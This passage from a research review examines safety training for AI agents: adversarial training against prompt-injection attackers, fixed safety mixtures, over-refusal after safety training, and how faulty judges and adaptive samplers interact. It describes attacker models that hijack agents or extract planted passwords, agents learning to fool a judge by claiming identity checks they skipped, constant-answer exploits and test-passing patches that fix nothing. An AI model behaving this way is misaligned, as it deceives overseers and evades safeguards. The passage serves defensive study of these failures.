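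OpenAI gave more detail in July 2026, when it described GPT-Red, an attacker whose injections it used to train GPT-5.6. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured how often each attack in one set succeeded against a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They split the attacks this way to create a hard test, but it meant training on almost the reverse of what prioritising the most successful attacks would select. They don't report training a model on the stronger half, so we can't tell which half is better for training. Under GRPO, the weaker half could well be more useful, because an attack that succeeds every time produces only unanimous groups.

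They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks in tests on these held-out tasks and on the stronger half of the attacks. Training on weaker attacks therefore seems to carry over at least partly to stronger ones.

OpenAI's companion post, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in a chat message rather than through a tool. It also says that the model's ordinary capabilities didn't suffer and that over-refusal tests showed no problem, but it gives no figures for either claim. Successive GPT models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training on the attacks.

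In a smaller but more informative experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that kept training alongside the agent. The agent facing the third attacker improved fastest and ended up most resistant to held-out direct injections. This result supports using attacks that change with the agent, but the experiment didn't test how a trainer should choose among existing attacks.

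### How old attacks start working again

If an attacker switches to a new pattern of attack and the trainer then uses only that pattern, later updates can erase the agent's defence against the old one, because the reward no longer depends on it. The attacker can then go back to the old pattern, and the agent has to learn the defence again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this cyclic learning in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*.

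The newest successful attacks may also cover only a small part of an agent's weaknesses. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang et al., 2026) tested six types of injection on the same tasks. The injections' success rates against GPT-5 ranged from 1% to 59%, depending on the type. The type that worked best on GPT-5 succeeded only 33% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was most vulnerable to a different type.

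Failure-proportional sampling can correct forgetting if the trainer keeps testing old attacks. Suppose an agent fails 2% of old attacks and 60% of new ones. The old attacks then make up 3% of the sampled scenarios, or about one in a batch of 32. If the agent forgets its defence and fails 30% of the old attacks, their share rises to a third. A trainer that deletes attacks once the agent resists them would not detect this forgetting.

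The simplest way to keep old attacks is to save their text, but the agent may memorise it. A trainer can instead save earlier versions of the attacker, which can write new injections for each episode.

### ARLAS draws evenly from every past attacker

Wang and colleagues' method, ARLAS, trains an attacker and an agent together on web tasks from the BrowserGym test suite and saves every earlier version of the attacker. They put invented personal details, such as a password, in the agent's prompt, and the attacker tries to make the agent reveal them. A program detects leaks by matching text, so the reward doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Some tasks were impossible because the page description lacked necessary information, so they kept only those that a larger model completed more than 20% of the time.

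Both models first imitate successful episodes from larger models, then train with GRPO in iterations. For each of the agent's episodes, the trainer picks an attacker uniformly at random from all versions so far. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, which encourages it to look for new weaknesses.

ARLAS does little to prioritise current failures, because drawing evenly from all attackers so far gives old attacks a lot of weight. In the fifteenth iteration, the newest attacker supplies only 7% of the agent's episodes. If every iteration has the same number of episodes, the first attacker supplies 22% of all episodes across the fifteen iterations, and the fifteenth supplies 0.4%.

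The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B on unseen BrowserGym tasks, averaged over three seeds. The first numeric column averages over four attackers, and the other two use the final ARLAS attacker.

| How the agent trained | Average attack success | Success of the final ARLAS attacker | Tasks completed against that attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 19% | 55% | 15% |
| On tasks without attacks | 19% | 48% | 26% |
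| Against a frozen attacker that revises its attempts | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Against the newest attacker only | 15% | 41% | 33% |
| Against all past attackers (ARLAS) | 12% | 34% | 35% |

Training the ARLAS agent against past attackers as well as the newest one lowered the final attacker's success rate by 7 percentage points compared with training against only the newest. Some of this drop may come from the agent's familiarity with the test attacker, because both came from the same training process.

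The ARLAS agent showed no sign of forgetting its defences. The attacker from the fifth iteration succeeded 24% of the time against the agent from that iteration and 19% against the agents from the tenth and fifteenth. But Wang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the agent that faced only the newest attacker, so we can't tell whether forgetting explains its worse result.

The gains outside BrowserGym were small. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 6.3% to 5.4% with ARLAS and rose to 6.6% when the agent trained only against the newest attacker. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against past attackers is critical for generalisation. However, SPAG, an earlier method they adapted as a baseline, also reached 5.4%, and it pairs only the latest attacker and agent. With Qwen3 14B, the final ARLAS attacker succeeded 12% of the time against the untrained agent and 17% against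 the fully trained one, so training may have made that model less safe against the strongest attacks.

The reward could be part of the problem. The agent gets +1 for completing the task and −1 for leaking information or failing the task. If an agent fails every attempt in a group, leaking a password in some and not in others, all the rewards are equal and the group gives GRPO no signal for reducing leaks.

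### CoER favours past attackers with high success rates

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that separates these outcomes. The agent gets 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely, and −1 whenever the attack succeeds, even if the agent also completes the task. Both models start from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can inject text several times during a task and adapt to what the agent does. About a quarter of the training scenarios contain no attack.

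Of the episodes with attacks, 40% pair the current attacker with the current agent, 25% pair a past attacker with the current agent, 25% pair the current attacker with a past agent, and 10% use fixed attack templates. The current agent therefore faces past attackers in a third of the attacked episodes it trains on. Running past versions of both models uses 16 of the 56 GPUs.

CoER keeps up to four past attackers in use. It scores each one by its average success rate across seven groups of tasks, S, and chooses which to keep with probabilities proportional to

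wᵢ = Sᵢ − minⱼ Sⱼ + 0.01

Suppose three past attackers have average success rates of 50%, 40% and 30%. Their weights are 0.21, 0.11 and 0.01, so their chances of filling the first place are 64%, 33% and 3%. This is similar to failure-proportional sampling over attackers, but it favors the most successful ones much more strongly.

The rule could miss forgetting, because an attacker that isn't in use plays no episodes, so its score stays the same even if the agent becomes vulnerable to it again. Unlike prioritized level replay, CoER has no staleness term to bring that attacker back. Averaging over groups of tasks also gives a low score to an attacker that is dangerous in only one group.

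Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on 1,187 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and a newer test called AgentDyn. One frozen attacker, trained as part of CoER, wrote the injections and adapted them to each agent's behaviour:

| How the agent trained | Attack success | Tasks completed safely under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Against fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
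| Without past opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| With past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| With past opponents, then on teacher demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Replacing fixed templates with an attacker that trains alongside the agent lowered attack success by about 3 percentage points, and adding past opponents to training lowered it by about 2 more. Each result is an average of three tests of the same trained model, so the figures don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

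Past attackers alone helped very little. In a separate comparison on 1,187 tasks, attacks succeeded in 338 without past opponents, 332 with past attackers only, and 313 with past versions of both models. But the comparison used a single attacker, so it was a poor test of whether old weaknesses returned.

Most of the improvement came from the last stage, in which two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed training tasks while the saved attackers tried to hijack them. Zhang and colleagues selected 5,760 episodes in which the stronger model finished the task safely and trained the agent to imitate them. FATE also uses imitation, but it trains the agent on its own repairs.

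They repeated this stage with fixed attacks, using the same number of demonstrations from the same teachers. For an agent with no prior reinforcement learning, attack success was 15.0% after demonstrations under fixed attacks and 6.0% after demonstrations under the trained attackers. For an agent that had already had reinforcement learning, the rates were 9.0% and 0.25%. Because the amount of training was the same, this comparison is better evidence for adapting attacks to the agent than the reinforcement-learning results are. The results also suggest that a developer with access to a stronger model may gain more from demonstrations than from tuning the sampler.

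Repeated attacks were more successful. After eight attempts per task by four saved attackers, the final agent failed at least once on 5.0% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test on an agent trained without past attackers, so the benefit of keeping them is unclear.

The improvement also varied between groups of tasks. In another test, with a single fixed attack template, attack success on everyday chores, initially the weakest group, fell from 68% to 5%. In banking it fell from 29% to 10%, which left banking as the weakest group. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 11 of the 16 banking tasks, down from 15, although its average across all groups stayed at 80.9%.

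### Attacks that the agent didn't train on

The demonstrations almost eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attacker, but they made little difference on a test called AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote attacks with kinds of goals that Zhang and colleagues had kept out of training. Reinforcement learning gave most of the improvement on that test, reducing attack success from 37.4% for the untrained agent to 15.8%, and the demonstrations then lowered it to 14.1%.

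*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested generalisation in a simpler setting. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solves a grade-school maths problem and then reads text that tries to change its answer. The text can arrive as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool result or a message from another agent. During training, the model earns reward for keeping a correct answer when the new text is invalid and for correcting a wrong one when the text is valid. An extra loss discourages it from abandoning sound reasoning.

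After training on attacks in retrieved documents, they tested the model on several kinds of attack. An attack counts as successful only if the model had solved the problem correctly beforehand:

| Attacks in the test | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Same templates as in training | 65.5% | 6.1% |
| New wordings | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Adapted to retrieved documents | 68.8% | 18.1% |
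| Designed with the defence in mind | 70.0% | 23.8% |

The defence did more than teach the model to recognise particular wordings. But attacks designed to get around it succeeded almost four times as often as the attacks the model had trained on, so a developer who tests only on familiar attacks could greatly overestimate an agent's safety. The hardest attacks came from a small targeted set, and the model used no tools, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often against a real agent.

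After training, the model could still use information from a text that contained an attack. When Mishra and colleagues put an injection in a document with useful evidence, the injection changed a correct answer 13.8% of the time, down from 58.1% before training. This makes it less likely that the model had learned to ignore everything it read, a form of over-refusal.

Robustness depended heavily on the channel through which the attack arrived. When models were trained only on attacks in follow-up messages, such attacks succeeded 18% of the time, but the same attacks succeeded 53% of the time in retrieved documents. Training on documents alone left success rates of about 26% for attacks in tool results and messages from other agents. Alternating between documents and tool results during training lowered the average success rate across all four channels to 13.9%. The rate for documents was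 5.2%, slightly lower than after training on documents alone.

This matters for how a developer defines categories. Suppose 80% of the scenarios in category B use retrieved documents and 20% use tool results, and the agent fails each kind as often as the model trained only on documents did. Its overall pass rate would be 90%, so a sampler that tracks only B's overall pass rate would select few scenarios from the category. If the developer tracked the two channels separately, failure-proportional sampling would give tool results about 81% of the two channels' combined episodes.

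## A fixed safety mixture at scale: Reflection's Beam model

Most of the experiments so far compare adaptive samplers with an even or random draw. A developer who uses a fixed mixture can improve on such a draw by tuning the shares between runs, removing tasks the model has mastered and writing new ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of mixture for Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters, built for coding, reasoning and agent work.

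Reflection trained two specialised models from the same starting point. One learned coding and other long agent tasks. The other, called the alignment teacher, learned to be safe, accurate and helpful. The safety part of its reinforcement learning used the fixed mixture. A final distillation step trained a single model to imitate both.

### A 5% share, mostly harmful requests

Safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. Every 1,000 tasks therefore included about 42 harmful safety tasks and 8 harmless ones. The other 950 trained skills such as following instructions and using tools.

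Most safety tasks were single chat requests. The rest were longer conversations with at least one harmful turn, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and agent tasks with prompt injections or dangerous tool calls. The judge decided whether the model answered, refused or "pivoted", meaning the model helped with something else, such as prevention advice. To pass, the model had to answer harmless tasks and refuse or pivot on harmful ones.

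The judge's input depends on the task. For a jailbreak, it also includes the plain request behind the attack, which helps when the attacker has encoded the request or hidden it among innocent questions. For an agent task, it includes the earlier turns and the specific unsafe action to look for.

Before reinforcement learning, Reflection AI applied a one-time difficulty filter that dropped the tasks the model already handled reliably. In the running example, this filter would probably remove category A, so no one could tell from training alone whether the agent had forgotten how to refuse. The company also tested intermediate versions of the model on a separate safety suite, which could detect such a decline.

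Beam's trainer also discards groups whose attempts all earn the same reward, so a fixed weight doesn't guarantee a fixed share of the groups that remain. Reflection AI dealt with this problem in another part of the mixture, which teaches the model to admit when it doesn't know a fact. It tried each candidate question 16 times, discarded questions whose attempts all earned the same reward, sorted the rest into five bands by average reward, and drew equally from each band. A developer could choose borderline safety requests in the same way, although the bands would become outdated as the model learned.

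The same report has some evidence on which parts of a mixture improve fastest. It models the average reward R on one part as

dR/dt = κησ_R

where t is training time, σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, and κη is a constant fitted on a single run. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones. Predictions based only on how often the model could succeed given several attempts had a correlation of 0.46. With pass/fail rewards, σ_R is half the payoff that Self-Evolving Curriculum uses to choose categories, so this supports the idea that training makes most progress where that payoff is high. It doesn't show that drawing more tasks from those categories would help.

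### Adapting between runs

Reflection AI responded to the model's failures between training runs. It built the safety data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning, in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, generated prompts to make the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those that succeeded to the data for the next round. In the final version, safety examples made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning set.

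A model given the company's safety policy generated several candidate target responses to each prompt. A judge discarded any that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model then rewrote the reasoning in the remaining responses so that it no longer recited the policy, and the final model was trained on these examples without being shown the policy.

Working in rounds gives people time to inspect new failures before the model trains on them, and lets them measure pass rates on a large test instead of the last few dozen episodes. But the mixture stays fixed during a run, even if a problem appears partway through. Reflection kept the alignment teacher's runs short, with regular human evaluation, partly so it could adjust such trade-offs quickly.

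### Refusals of harmless requests

The company measured the results on its own test, Iris Safety Evaluations, whose chat portion has 100 human-written conversations in each of 15 harm categories. During reinforcement learning, the rate at which the alignment teacher refused harmful requests (including pivots) rose by 8.3%, while the rate at which it complied with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation, these rates changed by −4.4% and +9.9%. All four figures are relative changes. If they compound and end at the released model's scores, the rates at each stage were roughly these:

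| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| After distillation (released model) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Reinforcement learning cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from about 14% to 7%, but raised the share of harmless requests it failed to answer from about 17% to 26%. Distillation then reversed more than half of the drop and most of the rise. A plausible reason is that the coding and agent teacher refused less, so imitating it made the final model more willing to answer.

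Reflection AI saw the same pattern across its training iterations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but proving that the 1:5 ratio caused it would require a second run with a different ratio. The figures cover only chat, so they don't show whether the model abandoned more legitimate tasks when it used tools.

Model size also made a large difference. In an early iteration, the company increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or training method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Perhaps the larger model was better at telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

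The size of this side effect varies widely between models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal before and after ordinary GRPO safety training in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. Over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 25.6% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model and from 1.2% to 6.4% in the 7-billion-parameter version, but stayed at 2% or below in two Qwen3 models.

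Their own method, Beacon, uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts and penalizes drift from the original model only on harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with Beacon had an over-refusal rate of 0.4%. But Beacon also trains the model on written examples of safe responses, so the separate treatment of harmless prompts may not be the only reason for the low rate.

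### If only unsafe acts count as failures

None of these experiments tests how an adaptive sampler affects over-refusal, so what follows is inference.

Suppose a sampler counts an episode as failed only when the agent does something unsafe. Refusing a harmless request isn't unsafe, so harmless scenarios have a failure rate of zero, and failure-proportional sampling gives them no episodes beyond any minimum the developer has set. If the agent starts refusing everything, the failure rates in the harmful categories fall and show only an improvement. A reward that penalises over-refusal wouldn't help much, because the agent would rarely encounter episodes where the penalty applies.

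The strength of the push towards refusal depends on how well the agent can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If it can't distinguish them at all, each mixed group from a harmful scenario makes refusal more likely everywhere, and each mixed group from a harmless one makes it less likely. If these pushes are equally strong, Beam's ratio gives five towards refusal for every one against, so the net push is two thirds as strong as with harmful scenarios alone. A sampler that drops the harmless scenarios removes the only push against refusal. An agent that distinguishes the requests well would be much less affected.

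Counting each unnecessary refusal as a failure would reverse this, as it would under worst-task weighting. After supervised fine-tuning, Beam fails on approximately 14% of harmful requests and 17% of harmless ones. Failure-proportional sampling at these rates would give harmless requests 55% of the safety draws, more than three times their fixed share of 17%. At the rates after reinforcement learning, it would give them 79%. These rates come from test conversations. Rates on the training tasks would differ because the tasks the model handled reliably have been removed.

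A developer who considers answering a harmful request worse than refusing a harmless one could multiply each failure rate by a weight for its severity. The harmless scenarios would need to resemble the harmful ones closely, because the sampler would soon stop drawing tasks the agent never refuses, such as booking a library room. Each harmless scenario should also correspond to a specific risk. For category C in the running example, a useful one is a scenario in which the user has already confirmed that the agent may delete the files.

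Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, generate similar pairs automatically for agents that operate a desktop computer. They take an ordinary task and add a hazard, such as a phishing page or a note with malicious instructions, while keeping the user's goal and the program that checks it. An episode's reward is

r = r_c × r_s

where r_c is the completion score, and r_s is 1 if the agent never triggers the hazard and 0 if it does. An agent that gives up and completes nothing therefore scores as badly as one that falls for the trap. FATE's filter on over-refusal protects usefulness in a similar way.

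Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on successful episodes from the hazardous tasks and examples of refusal. The refusals provided most of the resistance to attacks, while the examples of continuing safely preserved more of the agent's usefulness. They then ran reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, with no safety episodes in the mixture. The task success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, and the share of attacks avoided fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. For this agent, a sampler that added safety episodes during reinforcement learning would have had only a 2-point loss to reverse, although there was plenty of room to improve on 66%.

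Failure-proportional sampling, which draws the most difficult harmful requests most often, might also teach the agent more ways to misbehave if training includes an entropy bonus. This common addition to the training objective rewards variety whether or not the responses are safe. In a preliminary experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. On difficult prompts the model stayed unsafe and its unsafe responses became more varied, which the researchers attribute to the entropy bonus.

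### DR-IRL gives difficult prompts more weight

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test of failure-based emphasis across harm categories, but it changes how much each prompt counts in training, not how often it is sampled. Cheng, Ma and colleagues trained chat models on 1,000 harmful requests from each of seven categories. Their method, DR-IRL, learns a separate reward model for each category from examples of good refusals, then runs GRPO and multiplies each advantage by a hardness coefficient.

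The main part of the coefficient compares the model's current response with the example refusal. If δ is the difference between them and δ̄ is the category's average difference, this part is

s(δ) / s(δ̄), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The formula gives more weight to prompts where the model's response is least like a refusal, which are roughly the prompts it fails. (The paper says at one point that larger values mark easier prompts, which contradicts the formula and the stated aim.) The other part is a single factor for the whole category, based on how far the example refusals outscore the model's own responses.

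This emphasis is much weaker than in failure-proportional sampling. If δ lies between 0 and 1, s(δ) lies between 0.50 and 0.73, so the hardest prompt in a category counts at most 1.46 times as much as the easiest. In the running example, failure-proportional sampling draws C 18 times as often as A. This part of the coefficient also barely shifts weight between categories, because it is divided by the category's average.

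The fairest comparison is between DR-IRL and the same method without the coefficient. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1, and WildChat here means the refusal rate on toxic requests from real conversations:

| Model | Test | Without hardness weights | With hardness weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | StrongReject | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildChat | 67.5% | 74.2% |
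| Qwen-2-7B | StrongReject | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2-7B | WildChat | 72.0% | 81.5% |

The weights helped in every comparison. They also helped PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, whose StrongReject score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 with Llama and from 0.56 to 0.64 with Qwen. However, the increase from 0.60 to 0.88 is surprisingly large for weights that vary so little, and the results have no error bars. Cheng and colleagues also report refusal rates for the seven categories, where DR-IRL did best, but they don't include the version without hardness weights, so it's unclear whether the weights helped the weakest categories most.

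DR-IRL's safety training contains only harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, so it has no direct protection against over-refusal. The evaluation might not reveal over-refusal either. Cheng and colleagues use XSTest, which is designed to detect exaggerated caution, but they report only how often the model refuses and treat higher scores as better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use the same test to measure over-refusal, where lower scores are better. DR-IRL did preserve accuracy on school mathematics, but maths problems don't sound dangerous, so a model could answer them all and still refuse legitimate questions about medicines or computer security.

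### A revised curriculum for a purchasing agent

*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) tested a different response to weaknesses by changing what the training scenarios cover. The agent prepares purchase orders in a simulated company. When the evidence or permission behind an order changes, the agent should withdraw any orders that are no longer supported and keep the rest.

Both curricula had 3,000 scenarios. The original had none in which an order lost one source of support but still had another, and none with delegated permissions. The revised version included the first in 18% of scenarios and the second in 29%. Some delegated permissions end when the parent permission is revoked, while others remain valid. Abouzahra used supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with one run on the original curriculum and three on the revised one under different system prompts.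 These are the results on scenario types held out of training:

| Measure | Original curriculum | Revised curriculum (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Orders wrongly withdrawn despite other support | 26 of 34 | 0 to 1 of 34 |
| Orders correctly withdrawn after permission ended | 13 of 55 | 26 to 41 of 55 |
| Orders correctly kept because permission was independent | 12 of 18 | 6 to 9 of 18 |
| Episodes with an unsafe proposal | 63% | 19% to 31% |

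The revised curriculum almost eliminated the first error, so counterexamples can stop an agent from withdrawing too much. With delegated permissions, the agent correctly withdrew more orders but also withdrew more that it should have kept, even though the curriculum had nearly equal numbers of dependent and independent permissions. Even an equal number of harmless counterparts may therefore not prevent over-refusal.

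Neither curriculum covered orders that were acceptable separately but prohibited in combination, where the agent should scale back the last one. Before fine-tuning, the model handled 5 of 19 such cases correctly in one test and 15 of 21 in another. The four fine-tuned versions handled only 0 to 3 and 0 to 6 correctly. The comparison is less exact because the original model ran at a lower numerical precision, but the decline suggests that a model can lose an ability that its training mixture leaves out. A sampler with no minimum sampling rate for each category could cause the same loss if it stopped drawing a category the model had mastered.

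Abouzahra ran the original curriculum only once and changed several things in the revision, including how often a problem was later repaired, so the table can't show which change caused which result. The curriculum also stayed fixed during each run, and Abouzahra can't rule out that earlier test results influenced the revision.

### No direct comparison

None of these studies compares adaptive and fixed sampling across an agent's risk categories, though a developer may have done so privately. A setup like Beam's would make this fairly simple to test with two training runs. Both would keep safety at 5% of the mixture and use the same number of episodes, but one would sample its safety tasks according to current failures. The developer would then compare unsafe acts and unnecessary refusals in each category before distillation, which could obscure the difference.

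## Wrong judges, broken scenarios and exploitable rewards

Under adaptive sampling, each of the judge's verdicts becomes a reward and also counts towards the pass rate that determines what the agent practises next. A faulty judge therefore produces wrong rewards in its own category and also changes that category's share of training, which a fixed mixture would keep constant. Whether the share grows or shrinks depends on the fault and the sampling rule.

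### Which fault misleads which rule

In the running example, category D's judge fails every episode, and category E's judge passes each episode with probability 1/2. Agents can also learn to fool a judge. Suppose that in a category F, the agent must check a customer's identity before changing an account, and the judge looks for a sentence saying that the check took place. The agent makes the check in 40% of episodes. At first the judge's verdicts are right, but the agent learns to write the sentence without making the check. Once it does so in nearly all the episodes where it skips the check, the judge passes 98% of all episodes.

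The table below adds one faulty category at a time to A, B and C. An even mixture would give it 25%.

| Faulty category | Judged pass rate | Failure-proportional share | Learnability share | Share under learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: fails every episode | 0 | 41% | 0% | None |
| E: tosses a coin | 0.50 | 26% | 39% | About a third, from noise alone |
| F: before the trick | 0.40 | 29% | 38% | Depends on real progress |
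| F: while the trick spreads | 0.40 to 0.98 | Falling | 39% at its peak | Most of the draw |
| F: after the trick | 0.98 | 1% | 5% | Small |

D distorts failure-proportional sampling but has no effect on learnability, while E mainly distorts learnability. F is the most dangerous because its failure weight drops from 0.60 to 0.02, as it would if the agent had learned to behave safely. The sampler then almost stops drawing from F, even though the agent is still unsafe there 60% of the time. Worst-task weighting has the same weakness, and a filter that drops unanimous groups would discard about 85% of F's groups of eight.

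A learning-progress sampler makes the problem worse earlier on. If F's score rises by 0.58 between two readings while B's rises by 0.10 and nothing else changes, a sampler that draws in proportion to the change gives F 85% of the episodes. The extra episodes give GRPO more examples of the trick to reinforce, so the trick spreads faster and keeps the score rising. Failure-proportional sampling instead draws F less often as the trick spreads. This slows further training on the trick but also leaves fewer episodes in which anyone could notice it.

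### How common the faults are

*Avalon-M1* reports an audit of the 147 environments its developers used to train teams of agents on software, finance, science and other work. During training, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. In 60 repositories, the environment had leaked some form of the reference answer to the model, for example by naming the hidden tests in its feedback. Another 34 had misgraded work or contained tasks that were broken or impossible to pass. One public set lacked the reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed, and another included problems with no text.

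In 16 repositories, a constant answer earned much of the score. In one environment, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, and printing "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest attempt's score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score. A safety category made up almost entirely of harmful requests has the same flaw, because a model can score well by refusing every request.

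Some faults make a working category more like D. If a grader times out or a sandbox crashes and the trainer records a zero, the agent learns from that zero as if it had failed. *Avalon-M1* warns that these zeros are related to what the agent did, so they bias training as well as adding noise. For instance, an agent that makes extra checks before a risky action might run out of time more often than one that acts at once.

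The same run chose environments with a variant of the learning-progress sampler of Matiisen and colleagues. This variant scales each change in reward by how much the reward usually varies, and caps the effect of any single change. Under the published settings, one maximum-size jump would raise an environment's chance of selection by about half, and the effect would fade over roughly 140 updates. An exploit that spreads gradually could have a larger effect, because many small rises add up. *Avalon-M1* doesn't report whether the sampler drew exploited environments more often.

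*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows that the number of exploitable tasks also depends on the agent. Rajan asked language models to write patches that pass a coding task's tests without fixing the problem, then ran each patch to check whether it behaved differently from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks. A judge that seems sound at the start of training may have flaws that only a more capable agent will find.

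These environments test coding and other skills, so the rates may not apply to safety scenarios. But most of them check work by running programs, while a safety judge usually has to interpret what an agent did, which is harder.

### Errors spread evenly over the training set

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted rewards on purpose. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, they inverted every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem, with a fixed probability that applied afresh each time the problem came up. They then measured the model with correct tests on 90 other problems:

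| Chance of inverting a group | Peak validation score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.888 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

Each score is an average over three or four runs. The model scored 0.487 before training, so it kept about 95% of the gain from training even with 30% of groups inverted. The small differences are uncertain. When Plesner and colleagues compared late scores instead of peaks, the 95% interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

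The tolerance has a simple explanation. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is

(1 − e)A + e(−A) = (1 − 2e)A

where A is the correct advantage. At e = 0.30, the average update is 40% as large as it should be, but it still points in the right direction. At e = 0.50 it vanishes. The model probably improved even then because a penalty for answers without a code block stayed correct.

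A safety judge is more likely to misjudge single episodes than to invert all its verdicts on a scenario, and single errors lowered the model's score more. With a 10% chance of error, inverting whole groups gave a peak score of 0.891, inverting all the results of single attempts gave 0.864, and inverting single test results gave 0.854. The last two figures come from only two runs each, but a 9-billion-parameter GLM model showed the same pattern.

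Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model being trained peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores for it kept rising. An adaptive sampler that used the smaller judge would therefore have measured improvement while the model was getting worse.

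Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the point at which errors stop slowing training and start to reverse it. It depends on

J = (share of good attempts the judge passes) − (share of bad attempts the judge passes).

J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that passes bad attempts more often than good ones. In their simplified model of GRPO, the true pass rate p changes at the speed

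dp/dt = ηJ[p(1 − p)]² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. If J is positive, the agent improves, and errors mainly affect how long this takes. If J is negative, training makes the agent worse. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python problems showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

With a perfect judge, σ is √(p(1 − p)) and the speed is proportional to learnability to the power 1.5. This is another argument for sampling by learnability. However, learnability depends on how much the verdicts vary and does not account for whether they are right, which J measures. In category E, for example, the verdicts vary as much as possible but J is zero.

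### The same errors in one category

If the judge is wrong in 10% of episodes in each of five equally large categories, and errs equally often on safe and unsafe episodes, J is 0.8 everywhere and the agent learns somewhat more slowly. If the same number of errors all fall in one category, half the verdicts there are wrong. J is then 0 in that category and 1 elsewhere, so the agent learns nothing about that risk.

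Both judges are 90% accurate overall. If the second judge's accuracy fell to 88%, with all its errors still in one category, 60% of its verdicts there would be wrong and J would be −0.2. Training would then make the agent less safe in that category, even though 88% overall accuracy sounds good enough to train on.

An adaptive sampler can then increase the number of wrong verdicts even if the judge stays the same. In the five-category example, E supplies 20% of episodes under an even mixture, and wrong verdicts on E make up 10% of all verdicts. Sampling by learnability raises E's share of episodes to 39% and the share of wrong verdicts on E to about 20%.

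In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty rewards and conclude that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment they cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Presumably the other 60% of questions taught many of the same skills. If a judge is wrong throughout a risk category, that category has no correctly rewarded scenarios to offset the errors, and only habits learned in other categories could help.

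They also cite experiments in which a checker wrongly rejected correct answers across a whole domain, and the model stopped improving. This is close to category D, but the experiments didn't vary the sampling. None of the studies covered here compares samplers after planting judge errors in one risk category, and Gupta and Joshi's review mentions no such comparison. The effects of sampling given above are therefore calculated, not measured.

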